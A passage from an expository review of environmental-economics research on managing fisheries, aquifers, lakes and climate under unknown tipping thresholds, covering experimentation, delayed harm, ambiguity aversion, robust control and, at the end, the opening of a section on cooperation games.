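With the geometric prior, each step carries the same risk, but the manager eventually stops because there is more to lose after each step. With the heavy-tailed prior, the risk per step falls fast enough to offset the growing potential loss, so a manager who finds the first step worthwhile should never stop. If the gain is 12 and twenty steps are available, this manager takes all twenty, with an expected value of 105.5 and a 69 per cent chance of ruin.

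Taking one step to see what happens can also be the worst choice. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the threshold is at the very next step, and otherwise it is more than ten steps away. If each step adds only 3, one step lowers the expected value to 92.7, but ten steps raise it to 117. Only the first step is risky, so the manager should take either all ten or none.

In all these cases the manager can determine the number of steps in advance, and surviving doesn't change it, just as in Tsur and Zemel's aquifer. The only other thing the manager can learn is that everything is lost.

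### Probing on purpose

Learning that the threshold has been crossed is useful if the manager can repair the damage and then avoid the level that caused it. Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello (2014), in *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold*, study this for a pollutant that does harm only while it exceeds a fixed, unknown level. They measure experimentation as the difference between the best activity level with learning and without it. Experimentation falls as the discount rate rises, but it can both rise and fall as repairs become more expensive.

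A small example shows why. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width 1 above the highest level known to be safe. Each extra unit of pollution earns 1 a year, and a crossing costs K in repairs. A manager who learns nothing from past years faces the same risk every year, and so stays at the safe level if K is above 1. A manager who learns takes the risk of a new level only once, and can stay there for ever if nothing happens. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, an extra unit every year for ever, starting now, has a present value of 21. If K is 10 and there is time for only one trial, the best trial raises pollution by 0.275 above the safe level. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the best trial is only 0.05, because future earnings count for less.

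If repairs cost less than 1, even the manager who learns nothing pollutes up to the top of the range, so learning can't raise pollution further. If they cost more than 21, nobody experiments. Learning therefore raises pollution only when repairs cost between 1 and 21.

Groeneveld and colleagues also find limits at which the manager should stop experimenting. When repairs are expensive, the limit is the same whether the manager has two decisions to make or infinitely many, because a trial made close to the limit would narrow the range past it and so be the last one anyway. In the example, the manager should stop once the range is narrower than K/21, which is about 0.48 when K is 10 and about 0.1 when K is 2. The lower limit leaves room for several crossings and repairs, and Groeneveld and colleagues report from their computations that the best sequence of experiments can cross the same threshold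 several times.

In *Managing ecological systems with unknown threshold locations*, Rogers (2013) reached a similar conclusion for systems whose thresholds lead to a different regime. He applied his framework to a shallow lake, a savannah, a reef fishery and a koala population, and ran numerical simulations for the lake. A manager who accounts for the value of information generally accepts a greater risk of crossing the threshold, whatever the prior and the type of ecosystem. This result need not conflict with Tsur and Zemel's, because the benchmarks differ. Their town already counts every level it has reached as safe, while a manager who never updates the prior would treat those levels as risky again each year.

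Ecologists call managing in order to learn "adaptive management". Bond and Loomis list the Grand Canyon, the Everglades and the Missouri River among the places where agencies have adopted it, and they used their lake model to estimate the value of deliberate probing. They compared two managers who both think the threshold could be 0.2 or 0.7 and who update the probabilities each year. One learns passively, like the manager in Peterson and colleagues' lake model. The other learns actively, taking into account how the discharge affects what the manager can learn from the next year's data.

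If the manager is certain that the threshold is at 0.7, the best plan keeps phosphorus around 0.51, safely below it. If the manager is certain that it is at 0.2, the best plan aims for 0.68, because the lake will recycle phosphorus anyway. If the manager gives 0.2 a probability of 40 per cent or less, the best plan includes no probing. At most higher probabilities, the active manager departs from the passive plan. The active manager discharges more than the passive one when phosphorus is between the two possible thresholds and, for some beliefs, less when it is very low or very high. A plausible reason for discharging less is that it makes next year's phosphorus more likely to fall between 0.2 and 0.7, the only range in which the two hypotheses predict different amounts of recycling.

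The gains from probing were small. In one pair of simulated histories, the active manager did 0.4 per cent better over twenty years when the true threshold was 0.2, and 2.6 per cent better when it was 0.7. Bond and Loomis then ran 1,000 simulations of 100 years for each threshold. The active manager did better in 89 per cent of the runs with the high threshold, but in only 45 per cent of the runs with the low threshold, where extra discharge adds pollution to a lake that is already recycling. The average difference was not statistically significant for either threshold.

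Bond and Loomis attribute the small gains to timing. Experiments take place in the early years, which have little weight over an infinite horizon with a discount factor of 0.99. The lake's random shocks probably also matter, because they vary the phosphorus level and so provide evidence about the hypotheses without deliberate experiments. A passive manager would learn less in a steadier system. Both managers in the model also consider only two hypotheses, one of which is correct, and the lake can recover from every mistake. The results therefore can't show how valuable probing is when a crossing is permanent.

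### Warning signs in the data

Some systems change their behaviour before they tip. In the shallow lake model, a disturbance fades at the rate g′(x), which falls to zero at the tipping point. A lake close to tipping therefore takes longer to recover from a wet year, and each year's phosphorus reading resembles the previous year's more closely. For the lake with b = 0.6, the equation gives the following values if the model's unit of time is a year.

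| Discharge, as a share of the critical discharge | Phosphorus | Years for half a disturbance to fade | Correlation between successive years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.79 |
| 95% | 0.30 | 7.3 | 0.91 |
| 99% | 0.35 | 15.6 | 0.96 |

The pattern is clear in the equation but hard to find in measurements. With thirty yearly readings and a true correlation of 0.79, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.11, as large as the difference between the first two rows. Making that difference twice the standard error would take more than a century of readings from a lake that stayed at the same level, and by then the discharge, the weather and the fish would all have changed.

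Any alarm based on such data will therefore miss some dangerous lakes and go off in some safe ones. Suppose that one lake in twenty is about to tip, and that a test raises the alarm in 80 per cent of those and in 10 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 lakes, the alarm sounds correctly for 40 and falsely for 95. The chance that a lake is about to tip is then about 30 per cent if the alarm sounds and about 1.2 per cent if it doesn't.

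The test can change the decision only when the loss from tipping is between 3.4 and 86 times the cost of a cut that would prevent it. Below that range, the manager shouldn't cut even after an alarm, and above it, the manager should cut even without one. When the loss is ten times the cost, for example, the test reduces the expected loss by about half. Managers who face the worst catastrophes therefore gain least from an unreliable alarm, because the risk that remains when it doesn't sound is still high enough to justify the cut.

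Some thresholds give no sign of this kind. An aquifer refills at the same rate just above the level at which salt water enters as it does well above it, so the town cannot tell from its water-level record that the threshold is near. According to a talk summary published by the Krell Institute, on research that combines warning signals with optimal control, a system can tip "rapidly and with little warning". The method that Deopa and Rinaldo applied to the reservoirs near São Paulo detects a shift only after it has begun.

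### Research that needs no step

Outside research can help the manager learn where the threshold lies without risk of crossing it. In the step example with a uniform prior and a gain of 15 a step, the best plan without research is to take two steps, for an expected value of 104. If a study could locate the threshold exactly, the manager would stop just short of it, and the expected value would be 167.5. If the study could only show whether the threshold lies in the first five steps or the last five, the expected value would be 137.5, because the manager would stay put in the first case and take five safe steps in the second.

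Waiting for such a study can be better than stepping now, because the manager keeps the system's original income in the meantime and only postpones the gain. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, waiting ten years for the rougher study would give the system an expected value of 125 today, compared with 104 for stepping at once. This assumes that the study is accurate and that the threshold doesn't move while the manager waits.

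### When the harm comes late

So far, a crossing has been visible at once. Now suppose that the harm comes late, like the slow salt water in the earlier example. There is a 20 per cent chance that past use has already crossed the threshold, and after a crossing the catastrophe has the same chance of happening each year, with an average delay of ten years. After t quiet years, the chance that the threshold has been crossed is

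0.2e^(−t/10) / [0.2e^(−t/10) + 0.8].

This gives a chance of 13 per cent after five quiet years, 8 per cent after ten, and less than 1 per cent only after 32.

The rate of learning depends on the whole distribution of possible delays, not only on the average. Each row of the table starts from the same 20 per cent.

| Delay between the crossing and the harm | After 5 quiet years | After 10 | After 20 |
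|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten years, equally likely to end in any year | 13% | 8% | 3% |
| Average of ten years, mostly between five and fifteen | 18% | 10% | 1% |
| Average of either ten or a hundred years, equally likely | 16% | 14% | 11% |

If the delay between crossing the threshold and harm is rarely short, the manager learns almost nothing from the first years without harm. If the manager doesn't know whether the delay is typically ten years or a hundred, even twenty years without harm leave half the original doubt about whether the threshold has been crossed, and nearly all the remaining doubt is about the case where the delay is long. Roe and Baker, whom Liski and Salanié cite, argue that delays in the climate system will keep people from learning its true nature for decades.

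The speed of past use matters too. Suppose a manager with the uniform prior takes one step a year for five years, and harm appears on average ten years after the threshold is crossed. There is an 87 per cent chance that no harm has appeared a year after the last step. If none has, there is still a 43 per cent chance that one of the steps crossed the threshold. If the manager had instead taken one step every ten years, fifty years without harm would have reduced this chance to 10 per cent. In both cases the manager has reached the same level without harm, and under the unknown-threshold formulation would regard it as safe.

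Delay also reduces the expected present value of the loss from each step. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a loss delayed by ten years on average has two-thirds the present value of an immediate one, because the manager keeps earning the system's income until the loss arrives. In the step example, a first step with a 10 per cent risk is worthwhile if it adds more than 7.1, compared with 11.1 when the harm is immediate. Delay therefore gives the manager a reason to take more steps, even though it also leaves much less evidence about whether the earlier ones were safe.

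### Whether retreat still helps

A manager who may have crossed the threshold can still lower the stock before the harm arrives. Liski and Salanié compare the manager to a skater who hears the ice crack and turns back, which doesn't mend the ice but leaves the skater closer to shore when it breaks.

Suppose that holding the stock one unit lower costs 1 a year and would reduce the damage by 80 if the catastrophe struck that year. There is a 20 per cent chance that the threshold has already been crossed, and if it has, the catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of striking each year. This year's risk is therefore 2 per cent, and lowering the stock saves 1.6 on average, which is more than it costs. After 5.6 years without a catastrophe, the yearly risk has fallen to 1.25 per cent and the average saving to 1. The manager should then return the stock to its old level, which carries no new risk of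 crossing the threshold because the system has already been there. If lowering the stock would reduce the damage by only 40, the manager should never lower it.

Liski and Salanié built a general model of this problem. The planner controls a stock Q, such as cumulative emissions, and a catastrophe is on its way once Q has passed an unknown threshold. The planner sees only the catastrophe itself, which arrives after a random delay with a constant yearly rate μ. The damage D(Q) depends on the stock at the time when it arrives. They call the chance that a catastrophe is already on its way the "legacy of the past". It equals

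1 − [1 − F(M)]/p,

where M is the highest stock so far, F(M) is the prior probability that the threshold lies below M, and p is the probability, judged from the start, that nothing would have happened by now. In the first example, F(M) is 0.2 and p after ten years is 0.874, which again gives 8 per cent. The planner needs to know the current stock, the highest stock so far and the legacy, whereas the town with its aquifer needed only the first two.

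Liski and Salanié then consider two planners who are free of doubt. One knows that no catastrophe is on its way and has to decide when to stop trying new levels. If L(Q) is the net gain from one more unit of stock, as in the aquifer, and r is the discount rate, this planner stops where

L(Q) = [μ/(μ + r)] × [f(Q)/(1 − F(Q))] × D(Q).

The right side is the risk of the next unit multiplied by the whole damage, discounted for the delay. The other planner knows that a catastrophe is certain to come and can only limit the damage. This planner aims for the stock at which

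L(Q) = [μ/(μ + r)] × D′(Q).

A planner who doesn't know whether a catastrophe is already on its way should weigh the two conditions by the legacy, which is the probability that it is. Liski and Salanié point out that earlier models implicitly assume the planner does know. Unknown-threshold models correspond to a legacy of zero. Liski and Salanié read hazard-rate models as having a legacy of one, because the catastrophe in those models is always pending. The second match is looser, since in most hazard-rate models a lower stock also makes the event less likely, while in Liski and Salanié's model nothing can slow a catastrophe that is on its way.

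The best policy depends on whether a planner who is certain of disaster would aim for a higher or lower stock than one who is certain that all is well. If the damage hardly depends on the stock, the planner certain of disaster aims higher. The stock then only ever rises, and a planner with a larger legacy tries more new levels before stopping, because there is little to protect and the good years may be about to end. If the damage rises steeply with the stock, the planner certain of disaster aims lower. A planner with a large legacy then cuts the stock, waits, and lets it rise again as quiet years make a pending catastrophe less likely. A larger legacy makes this retreat longer, but the stock returns to the same level.

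They illustrate both cases with a pandemic in which too many infections may cause the health system to collapse. In their first set of numbers, a collapse doubles the death rate and lowers output by 5 per cent for good. A planner who knows that no collapse is pending stops at 50 infections (in the model's units), one who is certain of a collapse aims for 110, and one who faces no threat aims for 300. Starting from 32 infections, every planner under threat lets the number rise to somewhere between 50 and 110, and those with a larger initial legacy stop later. The second set puts more weight on deaths. Starting from 230 infections, the planner imposes a complete lockdown whether the legacy is 10, 50 or 90 per cent, and infections later return to 230 in all three cases.

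A carbon budget model gives a more extreme version of the first case. If the legacy is below a critical level, the planner emits at the highest possible rate until a finite date and then stops. If it is above that level, the planner never stops, which makes a crossing certain. A planner who overestimates the legacy would therefore destroy a climate that was still intact, whereas in the second case the same mistake would only cause an unnecessary retreat that the planner later reverses.

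*Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes* (Liski and Salanié, 2019), an earlier draft, states in its summary that a rapid past rise in the stock leads to caution and to less experimentation in total. In the 2026 version, the effect can go either way, depending on how strongly the damage varies with the stock, so bad news about the past can also be a reason to carry on.

Their reading of real policies is less convincing than the model. They suggest that Sweden's mild response to Covid-19 reflected a belief that the catastrophe was already under way, while the strict early measures in Finland and Norway reflected a belief that it could still be avoided. They also take the similar excess mortality over the three pandemic years as a sign that the different paths led to the same outcome. But in the model, a larger legacy leads to laxer policy only in the first case, where the final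 level depends on the legacy. In the second case the paths do converge on a common level, but a larger legacy calls for stricter policy, so neither case explains both the laxer policy and the similar outcome.

Liski and Salanié assume a constant arrival rate mainly to keep the problem manageable. If the delay were rarely short, the legacy would hardly fall in the first years, so a planner who had retreated would probably have to wait longer before returning. They also mention a related model by Guillouët and Martimort, in which crossing an unknown threshold raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends everything. Crossing the threshold in that model resembles a precursor that nobody notices, and the planner can't reduce the damage by retreating.

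### Stress that outlasts its cause

With Crépin and Nævdal's inertia risk, the delay comes before the threshold is crossed, while stress is still building up towards an unknown tipping point. Lowering a high temperature can therefore still prevent the catastrophe, as well as make it less severe.

In a simplified version, suppose that one degree of warming adds one unit of stress a year, and that 5 per cent of the existing stress fades each year. If the temperature rises by one degree at once and stays there, stress climbs towards 20 units, reaching 7.9 after ten years and 12.6 after twenty. Suppose also that the critical stress is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 40, and that ten years have passed without a catastrophe. Holding the temperature steady then carries a 38 per cent chance of an eventual catastrophe, even though the temperature has already been at that level for ten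 years. To keep the stress from rising, the planner would have to cut the warming to 0.39 degrees immediately. Waiting another ten years before acting carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe during the wait, but if no catastrophe occurs, the planner can then keep the warming at 0.63 degrees without further risk.

By the same calculation, a brief overshoot is less dangerous than it would be if the threshold were in temperature itself. One degree of warming for two years adds only 1.9 units of stress, most of which fades within a few decades. The manager needs to know how long the system has been under pressure as well as the peak pressure.

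Crépin and Nævdal (2017), in *Inertia in risk*, emphasise that the chance of a catastrophe ever happening can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas in the standard approach it is either 0 or 1. In the example, the chance is 50 per cent if warming stays at one degree for ever and 25 per cent if it stays at half a degree. The contrast is accurate for hazard-rate models, in which any lasting hazard eventually makes the event certain. It is less accurate for unknown-threshold models, which also allow intermediate values, as with Tsur and Zemel's aquifer, where the best plan had a 69 per cent chance of losing the aquifer.

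They also find that the best policy depends on the size of the damage and the discount rate in a qualitatively different way than in the standard approach, and warn that models without the lag could lead to substantially flawed recommendations. The Stockholm Resilience Centre, where Crépin works, presents the method as a way for managers to avoid unnecessary risk and gain time to react. The extra time is useful only if the manager can measure the stress. The planner in the example knows exactly how much stress one degree adds and how quickly it fades. If the planner thought that 10 per cent of the stress faded each year when only 5 per cent did, a warming of 0.63 degrees after ten years would seem to keep the stress constant, but the stress would rise from 7.9 to 12.6 units.

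## Ambiguity and robust control

The planner who misjudged how fast stress fades was using a correct model with one wrong number. A manager who suspects such an error faces ambiguity, which means not knowing which probabilities are right. Under risk, by contrast, the manager knows the probabilities but not what will happen. A fishery manager faces risk if the fishery has a known 5 per cent chance of collapse each year, and ambiguity if scientists' estimates range from 2 to 10 per cent and nobody can say how much weight each deserves.

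One response to ambiguity is to average the estimates, as the town with an uncertain hazard did earlier, which treats ambiguity as another layer of risk. Daniel Ellsberg's experiments, published in 1961, showed that many people instead prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones. Heal and Millner (2017) describe how economists came to treat expected utility as the benchmark for rational choice and later developed alternatives for decisions made with little information. Work on thresholds often uses two of these alternatives.

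### Two decision rules

The first rule is smooth ambiguity aversion, which Klibanoff and co-authors proposed in 2005. The manager lists n possible models, gives each a weight, and chooses the plan with the highest score

A⁻¹[w₁A(E₁) + … + wₙA(Eₙ)].

Here Eᵢ is the plan's expected value if model i is right, and wᵢ is the weight on that model, with the weights adding to 1. The function A rises ever more slowly, so a loss under one model counts for more than an equal gain under another. A⁻¹ converts the result back into units of value. If A is a straight line, the score is the ordinary average. If a plan is worth 20 under one model and 10 under another, with equal weights, its average is 15. But if A is the logarithm, its score is 14.1, so the manager prefers a plan worth 14.5 under both.

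The second rule is robust control, which Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into economics from engineering. The manager has a single reference model, believes that it is roughly right, and plans against an imaginary opponent who changes it for the worse. The opponent pays a penalty that grows with the distance from the reference model. For the fishery, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation becomes

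rV(s) = max over h, min over k, of { ph + V′(s)[G(s) − h] − kλ[V(s) − V₂(s)] + ξλ(1 − k + k ln k) }.

As before, r is the discount rate, h the harvest, p the price of fish, G(s) the natural growth, V(s) the fishery's value and V₂(s) its post-event value. The reference hazard is λ, and the opponent multiplies it by k. The last term is the penalty, which is zero when k = 1 and grows as k moves away from 1. The penalty parameter ξ sets how much each departure costs the opponent. The opponent's best choice is

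k = e^((V − V₂)/ξ),

so the worst-case hazard exceeds the reference hazard by more when the event would destroy more. If ξ is very large, k is close to 1 and the manager simply trusts the reference model.

In *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, Barnett, Brock and colleagues, including Hansen (2026), use this formula for sudden events. For a list of climate models, they let the opponent change the models' weights, again at a penalty, and note that this amounts to a form of smooth ambiguity aversion. Under a simpler rule called maxmin, which has no weights or penalty, the manager picks the plan with the best worst-case result over a set of models.

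### When planning for the worst means fishing harder

In the benchmark fishery with total collapse and a constant hazard λ, the optimal stock s satisfies G′(s) = r + λ. At a discount rate r of 0.1, a manager who believes the lowest estimate of the hazard, 2 per cent, keeps a stock of 0.44. A maxmin manager plans for the highest estimate, 10 per cent, because a higher hazard makes every plan worth less, and so keeps a smaller stock of 0.40. Planning for the wrong one of these two hazards costs less than 1 per cent of the fishery's value.

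Robust control works in the same direction. The rule becomes G′(s) = r + kλ, so the manager adds the worst-case hazard to the discount rate, as Barnett and colleagues also do when they value future benefits. With a reference hazard of 2 per cent, the results are:

| Penalty parameter ξ | Worst-case hazard per year | Best stock |
|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 2% | 0.440 |
| 5p | 3.0% | 0.435 |
| 2p | 5.0% | 0.425 |
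| p | 10.0% | 0.400 |
| 0.5p | 22.5% | 0.338 |

Ambiguity has the opposite effect if the manager fears that the hazard responds strongly to the stock. Suppose the hazard is 0.02 + b(1 − s), where b could be anything from 0 to 0.1. The worst case is b = 0.1 at every stock. Planning for it raises the best stock from 0.44 to 0.49, because a larger stock lowers the hazard in this model.

The worst case can also depend on which way the manager moves. Suppose the manager knows from long experience that the hazard is 5 per cent at the present stock. The hazard may be the same at every stock, or it may rise as the stock falls, by up to one percentage point for each 0.1 of stock. If the manager fishes the stock down, the worst case is that the hazard rises steeply. If the manager lets the stock grow, the worst case is that the hazard doesn't fall at all. A maxmin manager should therefore keep the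 stock where it is if the familiar stock is between about 0.43 and 0.51. Steady states are isolated when the hazard is known at every stock, but not knowing the hazard at unfamiliar stocks again produces an equilibrium interval.

In the unknown-threshold formulation, robust control makes the town with the aquifer more cautious. The town can avoid all the risk by keeping its stock constant, so fearing the next step more can only discourage it from taking that step. In the worked example, robust control replaces the loss W in the stopping condition with ξ(e^(W/ξ) − 1), which is always larger. The town stops at 0.59 below full if it trusts its prior, at 0.47 if ξ equals the value of the threat-free aquifer, and at 0.38 if ξ is half that value.

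### Ambiguity about a climate threshold

In their 2012 climate model with one unknown temperature threshold, Lemoine and Traeger assumed that the planner distrusts the probability of tipping but trusts the probabilities of ordinary temperature swings. They replaced the expected value of next year's climate by

A⁻¹[(1 − h)A(V₀) + hA(V₁)],

where h is now the probability of crossing the threshold within the year, V₀ is the value of the future if the world doesn't cross it, and V₁ is the value if it does.

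Ambiguity aversion changes both reasons for taxing carbon in that model. The first is that the tax makes tipping less likely. Ambiguity aversion can raise or lower what society would pay for this, depending on the hazard h. Suppose that V₀ is 100, V₁ is 50 and A is the logarithm. A planner who is neutral towards ambiguity would give up 0.50 to cut the hazard by one percentage point, whatever its level. An averse planner would give up 0.69 if the hazard is close to zero, 0.50 if it is 47 per cent and 0.37 if it is 90 per cent. The averse planner gives up less when tipping is likely because paying for prevention leaves the planner poorer in the outcome they most fear. The second reason is that a tonne of carbon may do more harm after tipping than before. In the climate model, ambiguity aversion often weakens this reason, because the planner expects a lower value overall and gives less weight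 to harm in the world where nothing tips.

Ambiguity aversion raises the optimal carbon tax in Lemoine and Traeger's model because the yearly hazard of tipping is small. Lemoine and Traeger raised the parameter for aversion to tipping risk from 2, its value for an ambiguity-neutral planner, to an extreme value of 100. For tipping events of middling strength, this increased the optimal tax in 2015 by 6 per cent. By 2050, the increase was 12 per cent if tipping strengthens warming and 7 per cent if it weakens the natural removal of CO₂. Peak warming changed by less than 0.2°C. The threshold itself had a much larger effect, raising the tax by up to about 40 per cent. The journal version, *Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016), also reports that ambiguity aversion raises the tax "only by a small amount".

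Titton (2026), in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points*, finds that the social cost of carbon is 12 to 50 per cent higher when the planner can't assign probabilities to tipping. This is compatible with Lemoine and Traeger's result, because Titton compares this planner with one who has complete information, whereas Lemoine and Traeger's neutral planner doesn't know the threshold. For thresholds below 2.5°C, Titton's premium is $20 to $40 per tonne of carbon equivalent. Discovering the tipping point early reduces the premium by only 9 per cent, so Titton concludes that cutting emissions in the coming decades remains crucial.

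### Preventing harm, or preparing for it

Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas (2012), in *Pollution control with uncertain stock dynamics*, asked whether more ambiguity should always lead to stronger preventive action. Their planner uses robust control because the equation for the pollution stock may be wrong, and can respond by cutting emissions or by investing in damage control, which makes a given amount of pollution less harmful. Damage control always increases with uncertainty, but emission cuts can shrink if damage control is cheap enough and responds strongly enough to uncertainty to substitute for them.

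Suppose pollution is 1 + e − m, where m is the emission cut and e is an extra inflow that the planner fears. The cut costs m²/2, and pollution does harm equal to half its square. The best cut is 0.50 if e = 0 and 0.75 if e = 0.5. If the planner can also pay 0.25 for dikes that remove four-fifths of the harm, the dikes aren't worth buying at e = 0. They are worth buying at e = 0.5, and the best cut then falls to 0.25. The planner who fears the extra inflow therefore cuts emissions half as much as the one who assumes e = 0, but is still better protected.

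In their 2011 draft, Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas noted that if the planner cannot change the damage-control technology, greater uncertainty always justifies larger emission cuts. They applied the theory to a calibrated climate model and judged it possible but very unlikely that greater uncertainty would justify smaller cuts. Etner, Jeleva and Raffin (2020), in *Climate policy*, studied the effects of new information that changes the ambiguity. They found that such information may increase both emission cuts and adaptation, depending on the decision maker's attitude to ambiguity and concern for the environment.

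Results for living resources and water also depend on what the manager fears. Vardas and Xepapadeas (2009), in *Model Uncertainty, Ambiguity and the Precautionary Principle*, applied maxmin to biodiversity management. Their manager plans with the "least favourable prior", the distribution with the worst outcome among those the manager considers possible. The resulting rules are safety margins and minimum safety standards, or precautionary harvesting. A plan can be precautionary in its harvest but not in its stock. In the benchmark fishery with no threat of collapse, if the manager fears that fish grow 20 per cent more slowly than expected, the planned long-run harvest falls from 0.248 to 0.197 a year. The best stock also falls, from 0.45 to 0.4375, because fish that grow more slowly are a poorer investment.

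In *Robust Control in Water Management*, Roseta-Palma and Xepapadeas (2004) compared the robust choices of reservoir managers who don't know the probability distribution of inflow with the choices of managers who do. Here fear of a bad outcome plausibly favours a larger stock, because stored water is worth most in a drought, whereas fish left in the sea are worth nothing after a total collapse. Suppose a reservoir holds 100 units and the manager wants to supply equal amounts this year and next. A manager who plans for an inflow of 60 next year releases 80 now and stores 20, while one who plans for 40 releases 70 and stores 30.

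### Several ambiguities at once

Ambiguity aversion can affect climate policy differently depending on which quantity has uncertain probabilities. AlphaGalileo's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* reports a model in which the best policy without ambiguity cuts emissions by 51.5 per cent compared with business as usual. Aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity raises the cut to 56.9 per cent, and aversion to ambiguity about economic damage raises it to 54.1 per cent. Aversion to ambiguity about the cost of cutting emissions lowers it to 48.8 per cent. Because these effects work in opposite directions, a planner averse to all three ambiguities may change policy very little.

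Barnett and colleagues model a planner who chooses emissions, investment in ordinary capital and spending on research. Two sudden events are possible. One reveals how steeply damage rises at higher temperatures. It becomes more likely as the world warms, and the model assumes it happens before warming reaches 2.5°C. The other is the discovery of a technology that ends carbon emissions, which research makes more likely. The planner distrusts the model's assumptions about the rates of both events, the growth of capital and knowledge, and the weights on 144 climate models.

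| | Full trust in the reference model | ξ = 0.1 | ξ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social cost of global warming, relative to full trust | 1 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Emissions, billion tonnes of carbon | 9.32 | 9.01 | 8.48 |
| Research spending, share of output | 0.6% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| Probability that the discovery comes first | 60% | 47% | 22% |

The last row shows the probabilities the planner uses in the worst case. Distrust increases research fivefold but reduces emissions by only 9 per cent. Doubt about the technology alone produces about three-fifths of the rise in both research and the social cost of warming at ξ = 0.05, and about three-quarters at ξ = 0.1. Doubt about the climate models alone hardly changes the social cost of warming, because reweighting them raises the average warming per tonne of carbon by less than 5 per cent.

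A planner who doubts that research will succeed may still do more of it. Barnett and colleagues explain why with a simpler version of the model, in which the discovery is the only sudden event. Distrust moves the median date of the discovery from 33 years away to 43 or 66, which makes research less attractive. But the discovery would also remove a major source of worry, so it is worth more to a planner who worries more. As ξ falls to 0.01, research rises from 0.75 to 2.9 per cent of output. With still more distrust, the delay matters more, and at ξ = 0.007 research is down to 1.6 per cent. Barnett and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations because their model is too stylised for a full calibration.

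### How to choose the penalty

Policy depends heavily on ξ, and critics ask how to choose it. Barnett and colleagues answer that ξ expresses society's attitude to uncertainty, so researchers shouldn't impose one value. They show results for several values and recommend examining the worst-case model that each implies. In their model, the steepness of damage at high temperatures is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.33, with an average of 0.167. The worst-case average is 0.211 at ξ = 0.1 and 0.274 at ξ = 0.05, and they call the latter quite an extreme shift. They also note that, leaving aside the reweighting of climate models, these two values of ξ have the same effect as risk aversion of 11 and 21 in a common model of asset prices. Readers who think those figures are too high for aversion to known risks may still accept them for aversion to unknown probabilities.

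Data can help rule out some values of the hazard. A worst-case hazard of 10 per cent a year is hard to dismiss after ten quiet years, because at that hazard they would still have a 37 per cent chance of occurring. Fifty quiet years would have a chance below 1 per cent, so a manager who still plans for 10 per cent after that is ignoring evidence. The manager could raise ξ as quiet years accumulate.

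The units of ξ cause another difficulty. In the benchmark fishery, the price of fish has no effect on the best stock. With robust control and a fixed ξ, doubling the price doubles the potential loss, which raises the worst-case hazard in the table from 10 to 22.5 per cent and lowers the best stock from 0.40 to 0.34. A higher price doesn't make a collapse more likely, so this result seems to be an artefact of the rule. Barnett and colleagues avoid the problem by using logarithmic utility, under which doubling all consumption leaves the loss from an event unchanged.

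### Plans that the manager later abandons

A manager who recalculates the worst case whenever new information arrives may abandon a plan that seemed best at the start. Suppose that salt water enters an aquifer when the stock falls to a threshold, which may be high, middle or low. The town knows that the threshold has a one-third probability of being high, but not how the other two thirds divide between middle and low. A survey will show whether the threshold is low, in which case the aquifer is safe. If it is not low, the town can afford only one of two barriers. The first works only if the threshold is high, and the second only if it is in the middle.

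Before the survey, a plan to build the middle barrier has exactly a two-thirds chance of saving the aquifer, because it works if the threshold is middle or low. The high barrier's chance could be as small as one third, so a maxmin town plans to build the middle barrier. If the survey then rules out a low threshold, the worst case for the middle barrier is that the threshold is certainly high and the barrier fails, while the high barrier still has at least a one-third chance of success. The town therefore switches to the high barrier, even though its original plan had accounted for this survey result.

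One reply is to bind the town to its original plan, which requires some way to bind later officials. The more common reply is to apply the rule recursively, as Lemoine and Traeger do and as Barnett and colleagues do. Today's planner works backwards from what later planners will do, and so never makes a plan that a successor will abandon. But this consistency can lower the worst-case chance of success. The recursive town accepts from the start that it will build the high barrier, so its worst-case chance is one third, although a binding plan would guarantee two thirds.

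Recursive robust planners also prefer to get information early, even when they can't act on it. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this preference but consider it a side issue in their model, because it is always present, while research spending rises only over part of the range of ξ. They add that others may disagree.

### Which models to admit

Under maxmin, the set of models determines the policy, and adding a single model can change that policy. If one more study puts the fishery's hazard at 30 per cent, the worst-case stock falls from 0.40 to 0.30, even if everyone considers the study poor.

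Van der Ploeg (2017) presents this insensitivity to weights as an advantage, using a model in which the planner doesn't know whether climate scientists or climate-change deniers are right about warming. When the planner is neutral towards ambiguity, peak warming under the optimal policy rises from 3.4 to 7°C as the probability that the deniers are right increases. As ambiguity aversion grows without limit, peak warming returns to 3.4°C whatever that probability is. In that limit, sceptics can't weaken the policy by persuading the planner that they are probably right. But by the same reasoning, an extremely pessimistic model would determine the policy once the planner included it among the possible models, however unlikely it was.

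Weights and penalties reduce this problem, because a model with little weight influences the policy only if its loss is very large. They don't help if the right model is missing. Robust control multiplies the reference hazard by k, so a hazard of zero stays zero however small ξ is. A town that treats every level its aquifer has already reached as safe will therefore still do so under robust control, even if the salt water is just slow to arrive. Similarly, the lake manager in Peterson and colleagues' study never considered that recycling might begin at a threshold, and would not discover this by distrusting the probabilities of the two models under consideration.

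## Several parties sharing one unknown threshold

The models so far have a single manager, but fishing fleets, the towns around an aquifer and the countries that share the atmosphere each decide for themselves how heavily to use a system that others also use. Each party keeps the whole gain from its own extra use but bears only part of the harm, so each has a reason to free-ride on the others' restraint. A threshold changes this problem because one party's extra use may then do great harm to every party at once.

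### A known threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, use a game to study how uncertainty about a threshold affects cooperation. Each of ten players holds 20 poker chips, which represent cuts in emissions. The first ten chips each player contributes cost €0.10 each, and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed pays each of the ten players €0.05. If the group contributes fewer than 150 chips, each player loses €15.

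Without the €15 loss, nobody would contribute, because a cheap chip costs its owner €0.10 and returns only €0.05 to them, although it earns the group €0.50. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone contributed.

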